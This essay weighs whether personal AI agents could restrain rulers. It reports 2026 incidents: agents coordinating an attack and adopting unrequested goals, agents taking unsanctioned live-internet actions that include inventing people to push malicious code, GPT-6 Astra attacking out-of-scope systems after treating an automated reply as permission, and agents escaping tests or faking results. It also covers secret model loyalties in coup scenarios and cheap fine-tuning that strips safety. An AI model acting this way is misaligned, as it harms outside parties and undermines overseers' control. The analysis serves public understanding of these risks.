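Some agents gave up their own chance of passing in order to run experiments for the others. This is the best evidence that agents adopted a new goal, since OpenAI had asked them to solve their own tasks, not to help a "collective". However, one researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may simply have treated messages from their peers as instructions.

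The circumstances were unusual. About 95 percent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, but OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block help with hacking. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they relied on Sol to read most of it. Wijk and colleagues admit they can't rule out that a model involved in the attack misled them about it.

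Later the same month AISI had an incident of its own. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking test on simulated networks, with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so there were far fewer than 19 separate lapses. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

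AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers here too, and had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly, though, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. But AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because with earlier models it had not been clear that this was necessary. The woman with the housing benefit had not told her agent to avoid deceiving people either.

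In September AISI reported another test, this time in a simulation that touched no real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. The cyber classifiers were again off. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked other systems.

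Astra often requested permission first, which the two older models never did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Busy holders may well give their agents similar replies.

Part of the rise from zero to 29.2 percent may reflect skill, because AISI counted completed attacks and a weaker model may have been unable to finish one. Much as in Machiavelli's dilemma about captains, the least able model was also the least dangerous. Astra may also have detected that it was in a simulation, which could have made it more reckless because no one would be hurt, or more careful because it was being watched.

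All three sets of results come from tests in which people told agents to hack something and removed the filters that normally block this. They show that agents can overstep their instructions persistently and in large numbers, but not how often a personal agent would do so while booking a train or contesting a parking fine. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, and that it has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. METR has documented 44 incidents in which leading companies' agents went against their users' wishes, got out of a test environment or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can turn that number into a rate without knowing how many times people used agents without incident.

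### A thousand citizens and a thousand copies

The armed-citizen argument depends on how often agents go wrong, and even more on whether they go wrong together. Suppose an official order arrives during a crisis and a thousand citizens must each judge whether it is genuine. Each has an independent 1 percent chance of getting it wrong. On average ten will be wrong. The chance that 30 or more are wrong is less than one in a million, and the other citizens can correct those who are mistaken.

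Now suppose that all thousand citizens leave the judgement to copies of one model, which has a 1 percent chance of a fault that affects every copy. The average is still ten mistakes, but the actual number is either zero, with a 99 percent chance, or a thousand, with a 1 percent chance.

| Who makes the judgement | Average number wrong | Chance that none are wrong | Chance that all are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
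| 1,000 independent citizens | 10 | 0.004% | 1 in 10 to the power of 2,000 |
| 1,000 copies of one model | 10 | 99% | 1% |
| 200 copies each of five unrelated models | 10 | 95.1% | 1 in 10 billion |

Real cases fall between the first two rows. People catch rumours and panics from one another, so they are never fully independent, and copies of a model respond differently to different instructions. The correlation between agents' errors, *r*, is 0 if one agent's error doesn't change the chance of another's, and 1 if they always err together. For *n* agents that each err with probability *p*, the variance of the number of errors is *np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A thousand agents with a 1 percent error rate make ten errors on average. The standard deviation (the square root of the variance, which measures the typical distance from that average) is about 3 when *r* is 0, 32 when *r* is 0.1,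 and 99 when *r* is 1. Even a weak correlation therefore makes it much more likely that many agents fail together.

The Hugging Face attack is some evidence of a strong connection. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, and Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing quickly joined in. But these agents were reading one another's messages, so some of the agreement came from their influence on each other, as it would in a crowd. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched used the board, and many of those had impossible tasks, which suggests circumstances mattered as well as the model.

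A thousand personal agents planning different dinners are therefore unlikely to fail together. But in a coup or a disputed election, they would all face the same forged announcement or ambiguous order at about the same time. The armed-citizen argument depends most on citizens' agents at such moments, which is also when their errors would be most closely correlated.

### Competing models and better training

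One remedy is for people to use different models. With five unrelated models and 200 copies of each, the chance that at least three models fail at once is about 1 in 100,000. Some group of 200 will fail about 5 percent of the time, but the 800 other agents can then notice. AISI's July runs give this approach some support, since only two of the seven models took unsanctioned actions.

That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the models are "unrelated." Developers train their models on much the same text with similar methods, and AISI's finding that every model it tested attempted to cheat suggests that some faults are common to all of them. Models from competing companies don't necessarily compete, either. According to OpenAI's account of the July runs, an agent built on one company's model used what an agent built on another company's model had left behind. A variety of models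 would reduce the danger of a joint failure, but probably by much less than the table implies.

Developers' main answer is better training, and OpenAI's test results support it. OpenAI says that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as unauthorised transactions, in realistic browsing and office work. ("Misaligned" means directed at ends that the holder or developer did not intend.) OpenAI also ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 of its own internal tasks. Astra produced 34 serious warnings and Sol produced 73, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket. In another of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra never did.

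AISI's simulation ranked the same two models in the opposite order. Both results can be correct, because a developer can train away the misconduct it knows how to test for, and a more capable model may still find a kind nobody has thought of. AISI says that spotting failures which earlier models never showed is an urgent and unsolved problem. A perfect score in OpenAI's test is therefore good evidence that a model behaves well in that test's scenario, but weaker evidence that it does so in others.

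OpenAI concedes that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. A model with a 1 percent fault rate has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 independent trials without a failure. Someone who has watched 300 clean runs therefore can't confidently rule out the fault rate in the example of the thousand copies.

Even a low rate of serious warnings adds up when everyone has an agent. Astra's 34 warnings in 54,218 tasks come to about one in 1,600, a reassuringly low rate that comes from the company that sells the model. If a million people each gave an agent one task a day and the same rate applied, there would be more than 600 serious warnings daily. This isn't a forecast, because a warning is not the same as harm and OpenAI's internal tasks are not a sample of ordinary life. But a developer can honestly describe the risk to each customer as low while incidents happen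 regularly across society.

### An actor in its own right

If agents choose means and sometimes ends, it may be a mistake to count them as the equipment of citizens or of the state. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on how AI systems function and does not claim that they are conscious or deserve rights. Lawyers and political theorists treat companies as actors because of what companies do and the position they occupy, and AI systems already screen job applicants, decide on loans and make financial trades with little human involvement.

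OpenAI says Astra needs safeguards against two routes to severe harm: malicious people using the model, and the model acting without authorisation. A gunmaker would need to plan only for malicious users, because a gun doesn't act on its own.

The programmer Simon Willison describes the July incident differently, writing that AISI "accidentally attacked other companies" while running models with their filters off. In his wording, the institute is the attacker and the models are its instruments, so responsibility stays with people who can answer for it. There is also a practical case for this view. AISI stopped all its runs within an hour of the alarm, and a dispute with another state or a large company doesn't usually end that way. For now, agents that misbehave in tests are perhaps best understood as something like dangerous animals, which act on their own while their keepers remain liable.

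Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on the dangers of AI, doubts that holders will stay in control of their agents. Chan and Ortutay (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*, quote his reply to the plan for giving everyone a personal agent. He noted that AI models, including Meta's own, had recently hacked other companies, and asked how Meta "or anyone" could control something far more capable. If he is right, handing out such agents would not spread power among citizens, because citizens would not control them. But he is talking about systems much stronger than today's, and the incidents of 2026 are only suggestive evidence of how those would behave.

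A more immediate problem for the armed-citizen argument is that a government can't tell whether an agent's attack reflects what citizens want. In September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and read files that were not public. Help Net Security lists this among a series of cases in which AI systems exceeded their limits during testing. An armed revolt gives a government some idea of how angry its people are, but when an agent breaks in, the government can't tell whether thousands of citizens wanted it, one did or nobody did. It can dismiss real resistance as a malfunction, or mistake a malfunction for a revolt and punish people who had no part in it.

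## Will rulers still need soldiers who can refuse?

A ruler who sends soldiers against a crowd can't be sure that they will fire. Repression needs officers to pass on the order, soldiers to carry it out, drivers to transport them and clerks to draw up lists of people to arrest. If AI agents can do all that work, the ruler no longer needs those people to cooperate.

### Why soldiers refuse

A soldier ordered to fire on fellow citizens weighs the punishment for refusing against the consequences of obeying, and citizens can make those consequences worse. They may shoot him if they are armed, but even when a large crowd is unarmed, obeying could mean killing people much like his own family, in front of witnesses, for a government that may fall within days. Using weapons can lose citizens the soldier's sympathy, since a soldier under fire finds it easier to shoot back.

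A soldier deciding whether to refuse an order also watches the other soldiers, because he faces a court martial if he refuses alone but probably not if his whole division refuses. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, analyzes this kind of dependence. It uses a riot as its example, but a mutiny fits just as well. Suppose that in a unit of 100 soldiers, one will refuse whatever happens, the next will refuse once he has seen one refusal, the next once he has seen two, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. All 100 refuse. If the soldier who needed to see one refusal needs to see two instead, only the first soldier refuses and the other 99 fire. The two units are almost identical, so a ruler can't be certain of his army even if it has always obeyed him.

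In September 1786, indebted farmers gathered at Great Barrington, in western Massachusetts, to stop the county court from sitting and ordering the seizure of their property. About a thousand militiamen had turned out to protect the judges. By the usual account, somebody proposed that the militiamen vote by standing on one side of the road if they wanted the court to sit and on the other if they didn't. About 800 stood against the court, and the judges promised in writing not to sit.

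The militiamen's refusal held off the government for about four months. In January 1787, other militiamen at Springfield obeyed an order to fire cannon at the rebels and killed four. An army paid for partly by Boston merchants scattered the rest. That spring, voters voted the governor out.

Something similar happened in Moscow in August 1991, when eight senior Soviet officials declared a state of emergency, confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and sent several hundred tanks into the city. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building, with tens of thousands of mostly unarmed people around it. A few tank crews changed sides and guarded the building. Officers of Alpha, the KGB unit that was supposed to storm it, later said they had been unwilling to do so, and the assault never came. Three young men died in the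 streets, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

Soviet citizens owned few guns, so fear of an armed population can't explain much of the soldiers' refusal to storm the Russian White House in August 1991. The plotters were also indecisive, and officers who later told the story had a motive to present their hesitation as principle. In October 1993, tanks shelled the same building on Yeltsin's orders. Soldiers who can refuse an order often obey it, and a ruler may need only a few obedient ones.

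### Violent and nonviolent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, is the best-known attempt to go beyond single cases. Chenoweth and Stephan collected 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, each with at least 1,000 participants, that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. They classed each campaign as mainly violent or mainly nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it reached its stated goal within a year of its peak and had visibly contributed to the result. By that measure, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones.

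Their explanation is mostly about participation. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 members and the average violent one about 50,000, because far more people will join a march than a guerrilla band. A larger crowd has more relatives, neighbours and former classmates in the security forces, and those forces have less reason to fear for their lives. In a 2008 article that preceded the book, Stephan and Chenoweth reported that nonviolent campaigns were 46 times more likely to succeed if members of the security forces defected. This is presumably a ratio of odds, in which case defections would raise a 20 percent chance of success to about 92 percent.

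Defection can't account for all of that number, since soldiers are also more likely to abandon a government that is already losing. The comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns has a similar weakness. People often take up arms because peaceful protest has failed or would be suicidal, so violent campaigns may have faced harder opponents from the start. The division between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also rough. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) found that riots were associated with political liberalisation in 103 non-democracies between 1990 and 2004, and many campaigns that count as nonviolent were accompanied by some rioting. Success has also become rarer. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) put the success rate since 2010 at under 34 percent for nonviolent campaigns and 8 percent for violent ones.

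Even after allowing generously for these problems, the data fit poorly with the armed-citizen argument. If citizens' guns were the main restraint on rulers, unarmed campaigns should have done much worse than armed ones. It seems more likely that both kinds depended on people within the government's own forces, and that unarmed campaigns were often better at winning them over. A ruler who no longer needed those people would be safer from both kinds of campaign.

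### A coup with fewer people

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, starts from that possibility. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and a large workforce whose output pays for both, and AI that could do all this work would remove that constraint.

They describe three ways AI might help a small group seize power. A head of state or chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. Someone with access to the training process could give a model a secret loyalty, which would stay hidden while the model spread through the army and the civil service. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers. The roles at stake therefore include not just soldiers but also the general who might warn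 a minister, the lawyer who might call an order illegal and the engineer who might notice something odd in the code.

Personal AI agents would not restore what this takes away. A soldier who refuses weakens the ruler's force, and if he changes sides he also strengthens the other. He knows the plan, has the keys and can tell his comrades. He doesn't need a weapon as good as the ruler's, because he only has to refuse to use the one he was given. A citizen's agent works from outside the ruler's force. It can make an attack harder and help persuade any soldiers who remain, but if machines have replaced them all, there is nobody left to persuade. The agent might instead try to break into the machines. The militiamen at Great Barrington only had to walk across the road to refuse, whereas breaking into the machines is a fight whose result depends on who has the better agents and how many copies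 each side can run.

Rulers also have a reason to hesitate before replacing soldiers with AI. A secret loyalty in the army's software is at least as dangerous to a president as to his opponents, and a ruler who replaces a hundred thousand soldiers with one model has to trust whoever trained it. Some rulers may well keep human soldiers because no single person can turn all of them against him at once.

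### How much of the work machines do in 2026

AI is replacing desk work first. Communist East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people in the country, and even more informers. Much of the staff's work was reading, listening and filing, which AI now does cheaply. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that AI can already turn scattered, harmless-looking records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. As AI replaces clerks, there are fewer people who might deliberately lose a file or talk to a journalist.

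Military staff work has started to go the same way. According to Amodei, the US armed forces use Anthropic's model, Claude, for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that Claude supported American operations in the war with Iran. In these jobs AI mostly helps officers, who still make the decisions and can object to them, but fewer officers see each operation closely enough to do so.

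Fighting is much less automated. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots, but people steered the machines. The operators of such weapons can still refuse, though they sit further from their targets than infantry do and there may be fewer of them. Nothing in use in 2026 could search a city house by house, guard ten thousand prisoners or hold a square for a week without people. The United States alone has about 1.3 million people on active military duty.

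Machines also need people to replace drone rotors, drive fuel to generators and keep data centres cool. Refusal by these workers can be powerful. In March 1920, right-wing officers seized Berlin and the army declined to defend the elected government. But officials would not carry out the plotters' orders, a general strike cut off the city's power and transport, and the coup ended after about four days.

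This is a check on an automated ruler today, but a weaker one than soldiers provide. A soldier's refusal to fire takes effect at once, while a strike takes days to work, and longer if the ruler has stocks of fuel and spare parts. Technicians are also few enough for a ruler to pay them well or watch them closely, and a power worker may not know what the electricity is used for. A government that wants to suppress millions of people still needs many thousands of others to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* is about systems that would do far more than those of 2026, and the stages of automation it warns about would not all arrive together.

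### Building refusal into the machine

If a ruler's AI could refuse unlawful orders, losing soldiers who can do so might matter less. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) makes the fullest case for such AI. It argues that AI agents in high-stakes positions, above all in government, should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. An agent ordered to falsify an election count, for example, should refuse even if the order comes from the president.

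O'Keefe and colleagues contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal without that limit. A henchman obeys the law when breaking it would hurt its boss, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped by the police. But it commits a crime when doing so would benefit its boss. People obey laws partly from fear of punishment and partly because they respect the law, and a henchman has only a version of the first reason. They think there may be a market for henchmen unless the law intervenes.

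Earlier proposals of this kind tried to translate a few rules into computer code. *Law-Following AI* instead relies on current models' ability to read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language and reason about them with some reliability. The law would place duties directly on the agents, without giving them rights, and would require developers to design them to comply. Fines and lawsuits afterward would deter many private users but would be less effective against officials, whom immunity rules often protect. For government work, somebody would therefore have to show that an agent follows the law before it could be deployed. Another suggestion is to stop AI henchmen from using large computing facilities.

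In one respect, AI agents could be better than human soldiers at refusing unlawful orders. A properly trained agent has no family to support and no court martial to fear, and it doesn't wait to see whether others refuse first. Many human soldiers have carried out plainly criminal orders, all of which an army of law-following agents might have refused.

Problems arise when the law is unclear or supports the wrong side. At Great Barrington the order to protect the court was lawful, so an agent that followed the law would have stood with the 200. In Moscow the plotters claimed that Gorbachev was ill and that the vice-president had taken over his duties, as the constitution allowed, while Yeltsin issued decrees calling them criminals. An AI system in command of the tanks would have had to choose between these claims within hours, using whatever documents it received. If it deferred to the government's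 lawyers, it would hardly ever refuse, but if it decided for itself, the company that trained it would have great influence over when the army obeys. Courts could decide instead, but the disputed order would often have had its effect by the time they ruled.

O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge part of this difficulty. They are unsure which laws the agents should follow, though they give priority to central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law. They would also let an agent sometimes take an action that may turn out to be illegal. An absolute bar on legal risk would stop much of ordinary government. But any allowance for risk lets a ruler argue that his order falls within it, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change the law.

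The other weak point is retraining. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by training it on only ten examples, for under 20 cents. Newer models may be harder to alter from outside, but a government that holds a model's weights can train it as it likes. To replace disobedient soldiers, a government has to find new ones, each of whom can also refuse, but it can change every copy of a model by retraining it once.

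A test before deployment does not solve this unless somebody repeats it after each change, and the tester of a government's own systems is likely to be another part of the same government. It would help if a court or legislature had to approve any retraining, and if the forces used several models from different suppliers. Even then, testers could miss rare failures, and an armed system might mistake an automated reply for permission, as Astra sometimes did in AISI's simulation.

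### Anthropic and the Department of War

A supplier can also refuse, as Anthropic did in 2026 in a dispute with the US Department of War (the government's name for the Defense Department since September 2025). *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute began. In the autumn of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on military use of Claude and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all but two restrictions, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

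Amodei defended the limit on weapons mainly by arguing that current AI was not reliable enough and lacked the critical judgement of professional troops, though he accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence. In an earlier podcast interview, he had also said that constitutional protections in the military rest on people who would disobey an illegal order. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. The government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with them.

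This second limit separates Anthropic's position from law-following AI, because Anthropic wanted to withhold some things that the law might permit. An agent that refused only illegal orders would have helped to analyse the purchased records and given the Department more or less what it was asking for.

On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He gave the company three days. If it still refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the 1950 Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei replied that one threat implied Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's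 products, and in early March the Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

The Department argues that an elected government should decide how its forces fight. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that a company that bars weapons development and battlefield management is no use to a supply chain of weapons developers, Freedom Bunker reports. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, dislikes Hegseth's methods but sides with the government because he thinks a state can't exist without a monopoly on the use of force. He quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson's point that nobody elected Amodei.

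Smith also quotes Dean Ball, who agrees that private companies probably shouldn't set policy for the military. Ball thinks the Department should have cancelled the contract and said why. Instead, it threatened to ruin the company, which Ball reads as a message to every American business: "do business on our terms, or we will end your business". Someone can accept Thompson's point about elections and still find Ball's convincing, since winning an election doesn't entitle a government to punish a supplier for saying no.

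The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that there was no evidence Anthropic would sabotage its model. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation.

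The majority had some evidence for this. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had asserted that a potential military operation would break its terms of use. The refusals are weaker evidence than they sound, because the California court found that the agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The assertion about a military operation seems to conflict with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations.

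Anthropic's two limits existed only in the contract, which made them much weaker than a soldier's refusal. The California court found that Anthropic could not technically enforce them or directly see how the Department used Claude. A soldier can prevent a shot by refusing to fire, but Anthropic would have had to learn of a violation before it could act. The Department could also go elsewhere, much as the governor of Massachusetts did when his militia failed him. Noahpinion reports that the Department turned to OpenAI within days.

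The appeals court's reasoning matters more for refusal that developers build into a model. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* says the majority thought Claude's training alone could constrain operations, even if Anthropic had no access to the model after delivery. The majority did not require the company to have bad intentions, though Steptoe reports that the dissenting judge would have. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says the government could use the ruling against other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs. The case was about uses that the Department considered lawful, so a model that refused only crimes might be safe from exclusion. But the Department could raise the same fear about any model that judges legality for itself, because the model might judge wrongly during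 a battle.

In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Michael said the same day that the Department was not using Claude for "war activities".

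## Do numbers of people still count when agents can be copied?

Madison expected citizens to beat an army because there were about 17 of them for every soldier. An army could grow only as large as the population allowed, and each man on either side fired one musket. A government that uses agents does not have that limit, because copying a model's weights takes minutes and costs almost nothing. The number of agents it can run depends on its compute and hardly at all on how many people support it.

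### How compute becomes capability

Every running copy of a model uses processor time and memory. An owner who doubles his compute can run about twice as many copies, or run the same copies for twice as long.

More copies of an agent help most when a job divides easily, as much surveillance work does. A government that wants to read ten million private messages can give 1,000 to each of 10,000 copies and finish in the time one copy takes to read 1,000.

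Many copies of an agent can also attempt the same problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent with a 5 percent chance of breaking into a system has a 40 percent chance after ten attempts and a 99.4 percent chance after a hundred. Repeated attempts help more when success is easy to recognize, as it is in a break-in. Someone who asks a hundred copies for the best legal strategy still has to work out which answer is best. Copies of one model also tend to fail in the same way, so their attempts are not fully independent and the formula gives an upper limit.

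The owner can instead let one copy think for longer, so that it can start again when an approach fails. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model solved 75.7 percent of the visual puzzles in a test called ARC-AGI, and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much compute.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on a research problem. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap in a total of 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two people who worked on the problem for a week closed 23 percent. The problem suited the agents because it had a score they could try to raise.

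### Where the returns shrink

The o3 result also shows how quickly returns can shrink, since o3 needed more than seven doublings of compute to cut the share of unsolved puzzles roughly in half. Repeated attempts have a similar limit. An agent that succeeds 99.4 percent of the time within a hundred attempts gains almost nothing from a thousand.

Another limit, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, comes from the parts of a job that agents can't do. If agents do a fraction *f* of the work and *n* copies share it equally, the whole job goes 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*) times as fast. If people must do a tenth of the work, ten copies make the job 5.3 times as fast, a hundred make it 9.2 times as fast, and no number can make it more than ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that Anthropic has already run into this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

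Thomas Kwa of METR tried to estimate how much research Anthropic gets from its extra code. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that coding agents have more than doubled each researcher's output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The eightfold increase in code may therefore have produced only two or three times as much research. He says others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

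The gains also vary between tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents succeeded on their own 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that serve its models. A government that bought ten times as many agents would therefore get much more done on some tasks and little more on others.

Nobody outside the companies can say when the returns will run out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's study of Anthropic, reports that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did before October 2025, and that METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. But the public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted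 most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative. Another limitation is that the study is about AI research, which may benefit more from extra compute than controlling a population does.

### Madison's sum with copies

Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer, worked out during the First World War how numbers and quality trade off in a gun battle. Suppose *A* militiamen face *B* soldiers. Each militiaman puts *α* soldiers out of action per hour, and each soldier puts *β* militiamen out of action. The militia then shrinks at the rate *βB* and the army at the rate *αA*. The difference *αA*² − *βB*² therefore stays constant, so the militia wins if *αA*² is larger than *βB*² at the start.

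A side's strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because the larger side fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more men. Madison's half a million militiamen outnumbered 30,000 soldiers by 16.7 to 1, so each soldier would have had to be 16.7 squared, or about 278, times as effective as a militiaman to make the fight even.

The formula greatly overstates the militia's strength. If the soldiers on both sides were equally good, it predicts that half a million men would destroy an army of 30,000 and lose only about 900. It assumes that everyone can aim at any enemy and fights from start to finish, and that losses build up gradually. It leaves out surprise, cover and panic. Muskets were accurate to perhaps a hundred metres, so most of the half million would have been out of range. At Camden, most of the militia ran.

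If each man can fight only one opponent at a time, strength rises in proportion to numbers, and Madison's majority can make up for only a 17-fold gap in quality. Some military analysts compromise by raising numbers to the power of 1.5, which increases that limit to 68-fold.

Agents fit the formula even less well, because they don't shoot one another. If a thousand copies find the same flaw in a computer system, the owner still needs to repair it only once. Lanchester's law is useful here only to illustrate how much advantage a large majority could have, and how quickly it loses that advantage when the other side can buy more agents.

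Suppose half a million citizens run one agent each, and the government starts with 30,000 and adds more:

| Government agents | Citizens' agents for each government agent | Quality gap the citizens can overcome, square law | Quality gap the citizens can overcome, in proportion to numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 16.7 | 278 times | 17 times |
| 100,000 | 5 | 25 times | 5 times |
| 500,000 | 1 | none | none |
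| 2,000,000 | 0.25 | none: theirs must be 16 times better | none: theirs must be 4 times better |

Madison held that an army can't exceed a hundredth of the population, so a ruler would have needed 50 million subjects to field 500,000 soldiers. The United States had fewer than four million people at its first census in 1790. A government that uses agents instead needs 17 times its original compute, or less if its agents are also better. Under the square law, it needs half as many agents if each is four times as effective.

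### What one data centre can run

At least one company already runs about as many agents as Madison's army had soldiers. Anthropic had around 30,000 agents at work at any given time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, which cites the company's September 2026 publication *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. These agents were doing research and engineering, and the figure doesn't measure how many Anthropic could run.

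Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee owned by SpaceX, can draw about 946 megawatts. A good home computer working hard on AI might draw 500 watts, so the site can use as much electricity as about 1.9 million of them. Epoch, a research organisation, ranked Colossus 2 second in November, behind a site at New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic. That site can draw about 1,037 megawatts, as much as 2.1 million home computers.

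The United States has more than 130 million households, so Colossus 2 draws as much power as 500-watt machines in about 1.4 percent of them would. If every household ran one, a ruler would need about 70 sites of that size to draw as much power. A majority of citizens would still have a great deal of weight if they all owned such machines and used them for the same purpose, but most households don't own one.

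Electrical power is also a crude measure, and mostly in a way that flatters the home machines:

- **Estimates and idle capacity.** Epoch says that about 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Colossus 2, that means anywhere from 1.35 to 2.65 million home machines. A site may also draw less than it could.
- **Efficiency.** Better chips do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) gives Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, 170 megawatts, or 18 percent of the power of Colossus 2. But it has only 7 percent of the computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026). Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing from each watt.
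- **Memory.** Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip from 2022, has 80 gigabytes of memory, and data centres join many such chips with fast connections. The best graphics cards for home use have about 24 to 32 gigabytes. The strongest models don't fit on one of those at all.
- **Sharing.** To produce each piece of text, a chip has to read the model's weights from its memory. A home machine does this for one person, while a data-centre chip can read them once and serve dozens of users at the same time.

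The gap may also be growing, because the record computing capacity for a single site doubles more often than most people replace their home computers. Epoch AI reports that it has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

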